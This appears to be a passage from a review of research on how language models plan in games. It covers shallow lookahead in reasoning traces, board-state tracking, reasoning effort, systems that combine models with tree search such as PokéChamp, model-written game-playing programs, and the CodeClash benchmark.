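A model can go beyond memorized positions and still not plan. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, using a game where players try to get four in a row on a board of four rows and nine columns. They had GPT-5 turn 9,696 written reasoning traces from 14 models into trees of the moves each model considered.

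The furthest the models looked ahead averaged 1.8 moves, counting each side's moves separately. An earlier study estimated four to six for people, though by a different method. Models that considered more candidate moves won more often. Once the researchers controlled for this, looking further ahead made no measurable difference to how often they won.

They then tried to predict each move from its tree. One formula used minimax on the whole tree. Another scored only the position right after each candidate move. The shallow formula predicted the moves better for every model they could analyse. When only one formula was right, it was the shallow one 1,236 times and minimax 512 times. The earlier study had found the opposite for people playing the same game.

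Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may ignore the deeper lines because it often gets them wrong, in which case ignoring them might be sensible. Another possible reason is that combining information scattered through a long text is difficult. Their results cover one game. They also come mostly from open models, because the big commercial providers release only summaries of their models' reasoning.

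### Losing track of the state

Giving a model more information can help a great deal, as it did for o4-mini when the LLM Chess prompt always included the board and the legal moves. But most of the models lost games of tic-tac-toe even though they were shown all nine squares on every turn. A model that is shown the current board can also still lose track of hypothetical positions.

In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tried to separate tracking the board from planning moves. They used the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. When asked for a complete solution, GPT-5-Thinking solved 30% of 50 puzzles with its best prompt. The researchers then supplied the current board, the valid moves and the previous move, and asked for one move at a time. GPT-5-Thinking and three other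 models solved no puzzles within the 50-move limit, and they often looped back to earlier positions.

This suggests that tracking the board was not the main problem, but the new format also prevented the model from keeping its plan between moves. A model that found a 20-move solution could play only the first move and then had to find the rest again. A fairer test would supply the board and let the model keep its notes.

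Results from a less familiar game also suggest that tracking errors explain only part of the losses. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026), three language models played a total of 600 games against agents trained for the game. The agents won about 79%, while the models won 11% and forfeited the other 10% with invalid moves. In some of those games, a model referred to cells that had disappeared when a row got shorter. Even if every forfeit had been a win, the models would have won only about 21%.

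### How much more reasoning helps

Rada and Lisý measured two models at three effort settings in tic-tac-toe:

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, optimal moves | 73.1% | 84.3% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5 nano, tokens per move | 1,055 | 3,527 | 7,248 |
| GPT-5 mini, optimal moves | 75.8% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, tokens per move | 351 | 763 | 1,899 |

Low reasoning effort causes some of the mistakes, so a loss at a low setting is weak evidence of what a model cannot do. Raising effort from medium to high added more tokens than raising it from low to medium, but improved play much less. Higher effort also does not make up for a weaker model. Gemini 3.1 Pro played perfectly with 876 tokens per move, about an eighth of what GPT-5 nano used at high effort.

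More reasoning helped in all three sets of chess positions too. Pleiss and colleagues argue that it mainly amplifies memorization, because 1,000 tokens cut the average loss by 22.5% in familiar positions and only 3.8% in strange ones. This argument depends on measuring gains as percentages, since in absolute terms the loss fell by about 5.5 pawns in the strange positions, compared with 0.4 in the familiar ones.

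How the extra computation is organized also matters. Kolasani and colleagues had three or five copies of o4-mini at low effort propose moves and another copy at medium effort choose among them. Against a weak chess engine, this system did slightly better than o4-mini alone at medium effort when it used three copies, but slightly worse when it used five. Some gaps remain at high effort, the setting at which the models in the Connect Four games failed to beat MCTS.

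### What the algorithm has that the model lacks

In DECE, a program with simple rules got much better results when it also used a simulator to search. But the rule-based poker bot and the Cattle Trade programs did well without a simulator, so exact data and good rules are enough in some games.

People can learn to force a draw at tic-tac-toe in their heads, so the lack of a simulator is a poor explanation for the models' losses there. It is a better explanation in Connect Four, where MCTS could run thousands of simulated games while the models had to follow every line of play in text. Giving a model the simulator and measuring how much of the gap with MCTS disappears would test this directly.

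### Why written explanations are weak evidence

A model's explanation may describe a plan that did not influence its move. Chen and colleagues tested this by deleting parts of three models' reasoning and having each model choose again. The table shows how often the move changed.

| What the researchers deleted | Range across the three models |
|---|---|
| The concluding paragraphs | 0.0% to 2.1% |
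| The conclusion and everything about the chosen move | 32.0% to 60.2% |
| The conclusion and everything about the main rejected move | 0.0% to 1.2% |
| The conclusion and the deeper lookahead for the chosen move | 2.5% to 4.5% |

The models' written reasoning does influence their choice of move, since deleting the discussion of the chosen move often changed the choice. But most of that influence came from the shallow remarks, and deleting the deeper analysis rarely changed the move. The deeper analysis may still have mattered, because the shallow remarks may already have contained its conclusion, or the model may have worked out the missing lines again.

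A model can contain information that it does not use, just as it can write out analysis that it does not use. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained three very small models on tic-tac-toe and examined their internal activity. This activity could be used to distinguish impossible boards from possible ones perfectly, yet the models still chose moves on the impossible boards as if they were valid. Examining internal activity is therefore not enough to show what a move depends on. Researchers also have to change the information and check whether the move changes.

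## Language models joined to search or writing the program

A language model often chooses a move without using the lookahead it has written out, whereas a search program bases its move on the positions it has examined. Researchers have tried two ways of combining their strengths. In one, a search program explores the game tree and uses the model for judgments, such as which moves to examine. In the other, the model writes a playing program before the game, and that program chooses every move.

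### How PokéChamp chooses a move

The agent in *PokéChamp* plays Pokémon battles with a minimax search that calls a language model for three jobs: proposing its own moves, predicting the opponent's, and valuing the positions that result. The model needs no extra training. A turn works roughly like this:

1. The program fills in the opponent's hidden statistics from records of past games and the model's own estimates.
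2. A calculator works out how many turns each attack would need to knock out the opposing Pokémon.
3. The model reads the position, the recent turns and the calculator's results, and proposes a few actions. The program adds the calculator's favourite attack and the switch that Abyssal, a heuristic bot, would make.
4. The model predicts the opponent's most likely actions.
5. A simulator plays out each pair of actions, using average results for random effects such as missed attacks.
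6. When the search reaches its depth limit, the model scores each position, considering such things as how many Pokémon each side has left.
7. The program picks the action with the best worst case.

The calculator uses the game's damage formula:

damage = ((0.4 × *level* + 2) × *power* × *A*/*D* / 50 + 2) × modifiers

where *A* is the attacker's attack statistic and *D* the defender's defence. At level 100, an attack with a power of 90 between Pokémon with equal statistics does about 78 points of damage. If the attack's type is strong against the defender's, a modifier doubles this to 155. A defender with 300 health would then survive one hit instead of three. The calculator does this arithmetic exactly, so the model does not have to.

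The model helps the search mainly by shrinking the tree. Two turns can unfold in 6,561 ways if each player has nine options per turn, but in only 81 if the model narrows those to three.

Minimax does not quite fit the game, because the two players choose at the same time. The search plays cautiously, as if the opponent could see its move first, and it never deliberately varies its choices. The model's predictions are also rough, since in a test on records of human battles its first guess matched the opponent's actual move only 13% to 16% of the time, although several moves are often reasonable.

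### What the model and the search each add

With GPT-4o, PokéChamp won 76% of its battles against PokéLLMon, the best earlier language-model bot, and 84% against Abyssal, the strongest heuristic bot. Each pairing had at least 25 battles. With exactly 25, the 95% intervals would be 57% to 89% and 65% to 94%, so PokéChamp was very probably stronger than both bots, though the margin is uncertain.

The table shows win rates against Abyssal in four formats. The one-step bot uses PokéChamp's calculator without a language model, and PokéLLMon uses GPT-4o without a tree search.

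| Player | Chosen teams | Identical teams | Random teams | Random teams with Dynamax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PokéChamp, GPT-4o | 84% | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| PokéChamp, Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 83% | 64% | 52% |
| PokéLLMon, GPT-4o | 40% | 60% | 56% | 36% |
| One-step bot | 44% | 56% | 44% | 16% |

(Dynamax temporarily makes a Pokémon stronger. The battles with identical teams also left out a mechanic that changes a Pokémon's type.)

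With chosen teams, the calculator and the earlier GPT-4o bot each lost more often than they won, while the combined system won easily. Its 40-point lead over the one-step bot has an interval of about 16 to 64 points, again assuming 25 battles each. The choice of model also seems to matter, since the same software won only 56% of its battles with the small Llama model. That version still won 64% of its battles against PokéLLMon, which used the much larger GPT-4o.

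PokéLLMon is an imperfect stand-in for the model alone because it also uses different prompts and has less information. The paper does not remove the three parts that the model fills one at a time, so it is unclear which of them produced the gain. A useful test would be to keep the search tree but replace the model's position scores with a simple count of remaining health.

Against people online, PokéChamp ran out of time in about a third of its games. It won 76% of the rest, or about 51% of all its games. The paper's estimate that it ranks in the top 10% to 30% of players excludes the losses on time. Players who knew they were facing PokéChamp also found that they could get it to keep using an attack by switching back and forth between two Pokémon that resist it.

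### Search outside the model and inside it

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a model to carry out nearly all the steps of a search. The model can list the legal moves in a position, with an estimated chance of winning for each, and write out the position that follows a given move. It has 2.7 billion parameters and the same architecture as Gemini, but its training data consisted only of game positions and moves written as text. For chess, the researchers labelled the moves with Stockfish's evaluations.

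In *external search*, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) and calls the model at every new position. The model supplies the legal moves, their values and the next position, so in chess the search needs no rules engine. The program gives each move a starting probability of

*P* = (1 − *ε*) × *p* + *ε*/*L*

where *p* is a probability based on the model's values for its top few moves (zero for all the others), *L* is the number of legal moves and *ε* is a small constant. If *ε* is 0.1 and there are 20 legal moves, a move outside the model's favourites still gets 0.5%, so the search can discover that the model underrated it. If the model returns text that the program cannot read, the search avoids that branch.

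In *internal search*, the model writes the whole search tree in a single reply. Schultz and colleagues trained it further on minimax trees written as text, with each position's best moves, their values and the final choice. In one example, the model first rates a move to d6 best, then examines three lines one step further and switches to a capture on g6, the only winning move. The model produced a tree of the requested size in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and its play improved as the trees grew. The researchers stopped games once a side was 12 pawns ahead, because the model sometimes moved aimlessly in won positions. The results therefore measure how well it reaches a winning position, not whether it can finish the game.

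External search allows a direct comparison of the parts. These Elo ratings set plain MCTS with random playouts at zero in each game:

| Player | Chess | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MCTS, 100 simulations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model alone | 1317 | 98 | 713 |
| Model with MCTS, 100 simulations | 1435 | 342 | 884 |
| Model with MCTS, 500 simulations | 1592 | 445 | 1048 |

In chess, most of the strength comes from the model. In Connect Four, the model alone is only slightly better than plain MCTS, and adding 100 simulations to the model gains more than twice that margin. Part of the apparent gain from search comes from a better way of turning the model's output into a value, which the combined system also uses. That change alone was worth 50 points in chess. Excluding that gain, 100 simulations added 68 points, for an expected score of about 60% against the model alone, and 2,000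 simulations added 340 points, for about 88%.

Schultz and colleagues describe the chess results as grandmaster level. They estimate the model's rating at 3209 with a search of 2,000 simulations and 2923 without search, so it hardly needed search to reach that level. Both ratings come from games against engines, not grandmasters, and use a scale for fast chess, which the version with search was too slow to play.

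These results also do not show how much search would help a chatbot. The model cannot hold a conversation, and it learned to evaluate chess positions from Stockfish. It chose a legal move 99.6% of the time on randomly generated boards, while the general models that Pleiss and colleagues tested on randomly arranged positions made illegal moves more than half the time. A search that relied on one of those models to track the board would soon explore positions that cannot occur.

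### A model that writes the search

In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (September 2026), Li, Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 3.5 Flash write game-playing programs in C++. The model works only before the game. It proposes a change to an existing program, and the system compiles the new version, plays it against an opponent and records the score. Programs that do well become the starting point for further changes. When a program convincingly beats the current opponent, it becomes the next opponent.

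Each player has two parts. The search mechanism decides which moves to explore and how to combine the results, and it has to work in every game. The game knowledge consists of rules for one game that suggest moves, value positions and, where necessary, guess hidden cards. A poor search could look good because it came with excellent rules, so the system compares each new search with a standard one that uses the same rules. One of its two measures for the search is

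amplification = (*F*(new) − *F*(standard)) / (*F*(best possible) − *F*(standard))

where *F* is the average result. If the standard search averages 0.2 in a game where a win is worth 1, and the new one averages 0.6, the amplification is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The new search has closed half the remaining gap. This puts games with different scoring on the same scale.

The researchers ran the whole process five times on 50 training games. They then compared the resulting search mechanisms with 15 established versions of MCTS, giving every program the same game knowledge and 50 milliseconds per move. The table shows how often the new mechanisms ranked above PUCT, the version AlphaZero uses.

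| Set of games | Number of games | Share in which the new search ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | 50 | 65.2% |
| Games not used in training | 19 | 62.2% |
| Computer-generated games | 360 | 70.4% |
| Games with neural networks as the knowledge | 17 | 52.9% |

The advantage carried over to unfamiliar games but not to neural networks, where the two were about even. The inventions are modest. One program multiplies the exploration bonus by 1 + 0.05 × ln *L*, where *L* is the number of legal moves. With 100 legal moves, this raises the bonus by 23%. The program adds another 25% if information is hidden. When the researchers removed its new features one at a time, results in the ordinary games sometimes got worse and sometimes improved, so it is unclear which features matter.

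They also measured *exploitability*, the amount an ideal opponent could gain against a player, in three small games with hidden information. With random playouts and no model-written game knowledge, the new search did better at Leduc poker with 100 simulations than PUCT did with 1,000. Model-written rules for choosing moves and valuing positions reduced its exploitability to 0.91, but adding the model's rules for guessing hidden cards raised it to 1.21. Those rules infer the opponent's cards from earlier actions, so a deceptive opponent can exploit them.

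### Results against specialist engines

The same study matched the programs against game-specific engines in ten games. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so an even match gives 50%. This also holds in Hearts, a four-player card game, because two copies of each program play. In bridge, two copies of one program play as partners against two of the other.

The table gives averages over the five runs, with 1,600 simulations per move. The engines played at their weakest tested setting, except WBridge5, which has only one setting. The last column shows how the full program did against its own move-choosing rules without search.

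| Game | Engine | Score against the engine | Score against its own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | Egaroucid | 39.6% | 100.0% |
| Hearts | Xinxin | 39.6% | 46.1% |
| Bridge | WBridge5 | 13.2% | 66.5% |
| Go, 9 × 9 board | KataGo | 9.6% | 93.8% |
| Chess | Stockfish | 4.7% | 60.5% |
| Gomoku | Gomoku Engine | 3.6% | 91.9% |
| Go, 13 × 13 board | KataGo | 2.2% | 92.9% |
| Checkers | Kingsrow | 1.1% | 100.0% |
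| Shogi | YaneuraOu | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Hex | KataHex | 0.0% | 97.1% |

On average, the programs lost to every engine, even though the engines were severely handicapped. Stockfish played at skill level 0 and could examine only 1,000 positions per move. At their middle settings, Stockfish, with 20,000 positions, and Egaroucid both won every game. Hearts was the exception, where the programs scored 31% to 32% even against Xinxin's strongest setting.

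Search helped a lot in most of these games, but it could not make up for poor game knowledge. In shogi, the full program almost always beat its own rules played without search, yet it lost practically every game to the engine. In Hearts, search did not help. Li and colleagues suggest this is partly due to strategy fusion, because the search evaluates each imagined deal as if the cards were face up.

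Individual runs varied widely around the averages. In Hearts, two of the five runs scored between 51% and 66% against Xinxin at its weakest setting, depending on the number of simulations, and the other three scored between 21% and 33%. In Othello with 1,600 simulations, one run scored 86.1% and another lost every game. Li and colleagues traced both results to the code. The better program gives positions finely graded values, while the other gives nearly all positions values close to the maximum or minimum, which makes a good position hard to distinguish from a slightly better one during search. In bridge, one run repeatedly bid for contracts it could not make and lost more than 5,000 points per deal.

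Gemini 3.5 Flash did not play any of these games itself. The study can therefore separate the search from the rules, but it cannot show whether the model plays better through its programs than it would directly.

### CodeClash and bots written by people

In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), eight models wrote bots and improved them between rounds. At the start of each round, a model can take up to 30 steps to edit its bot. The bots then play, and the models receive the game records. The only information a model keeps from earlier rounds is in the notes and files it has saved. The study ran 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds in six games, including poker and Core War, where programs try to disable each other in a shared computer memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall rating, with GPT-5 and o3 close behind. LLM Skirmish has a similar format with five rounds, and gives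 models up to three attempts to fix a script that fails its initial check.

In CodeClash, the best model won no rounds against one expert's bot. A revised version of the paper adds a broader test, in which models climb ladders of bots written by people. They start against the weakest bot and get seven rounds to beat each one. The ladder for RobotRumble, a battle between teams of robots, has 58 bots, and the one for Core War has 264. No model finished either ladder. The table gives the rank of the strongest bot each model beat in its best run out of five, and the model's rating against other models.

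| Model | RobotRumble: rating | RobotRumble: rank reached | Core War: rating | Core War: rank reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1423 | 43 | 1641 | 205 |
| GPT-5 | 1293 | 51 | 1199 | 201 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1092 | 57 | 926 | 260 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1044 | 54 | 1043 | 233 |

It is unclear whether rank 1 on the ladder is the strongest bot or the weakest. The paper describes the ladder order as broadly consistent with the ratings and reports a substantial gap between models and human experts. Both statements make more sense if rank 1 is the strongest bot, in which case Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat 16 of the 58 RobotRumble bots and GPT-5 mini beat only two. But the paper also calls GPT-5 mini's rank of 57 the best result in RobotRumble, which would mean that it beat every bot except the strongest and that the ladder order is nearly the reverse of the ratings. The results could therefore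 mean that models nearly match the best human-written bots or that they lose to most of them.

The rule for moving up is also inconsistent. The main text says a bot must win a majority of the seven rounds, including the last, while the appendix says it needs only three wins, including the last. If the rounds were independent, a bot as strong as its opponent would advance about 45% of the time under the appendix's rule and 33% under the main text's rule.

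Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge the records of how the models worked and checked a sample by hand, with 88% to 94% agreement. Every model except the two Claude models made changes unsupported by its analysis or tests in more than 65% of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 20%. In BattleSnake, a survival game on a grid, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an unsupported explanation for a defeat in 46% of rounds, often after reading only the first lines of one game record.

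Models also rarely recovered after losing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds but less than a third of those after a loss. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to adapt. Some of the drop occurs because a model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a strong opponent. Comparing rounds against the same opponent would give a fairer measure.

Access to the opponent's code did not reliably help either. In a separate Core War test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at the code in 99.3% of rounds, and its win rate fell by 1.8 points. GPT-5 looked at it in 12.8% of rounds, and its win rate rose by 7.8 points.

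### Why a sound strategy can fail move by move

A chess player can state the rule "do not leave pieces undefended" in one sentence, but has to check every piece on every move to follow it. If a model gets that check right 98% of the time, it will play only about 45% of 40-move games without a slip. A program with a correctly written check applies it every time. Its author can also test it before the game and needs to fix each error only once.

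Several results fit this explanation. In the StarCraft II system of Ma and colleagues, a hand-written rule had to enforce GPT-6 Astra's plan for a second base, and the models that Chen and colleagues studied seldom acted on their own lookahead. The C++ programs are a more controlled comparison, because the game knowledge comes from the same model with and without search. In seven of the ten games, the program with search won more than 90% of its matches against the rules alone, so the written knowledge was far more useful when a program could apply it to thousands of future positions.

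Chess may be a game that a model plays better by choosing its own moves than by writing a program. The model-written programs scored under 5% against Stockfish's lowest skill level, which Schultz and colleagues place at about 1320 when Stockfish has two seconds per move. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an earlier model in the same family, is rated 1866 at medium effort on the Lichess-scale leaderboard when it chooses its own moves. The two ratings are on different scales. The C++ search also had to work for many games, so a program written only for chess would probably do better. Still, a model trained on many chess games may recognize good moves without being able to easily write code that finds them.

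A direct test would have the same model play a game and write a program to play it. The model could play 100 games of Connect Four against a fixed Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) program, then write a bot to play another 100 against the same opponent. Researchers could also ask the model to describe its strategy beforehand and count how many of its moves depart from it. This would show whether the model lost because its strategy was bad or because it failed to follow a good one, which win rates alone cannot show.
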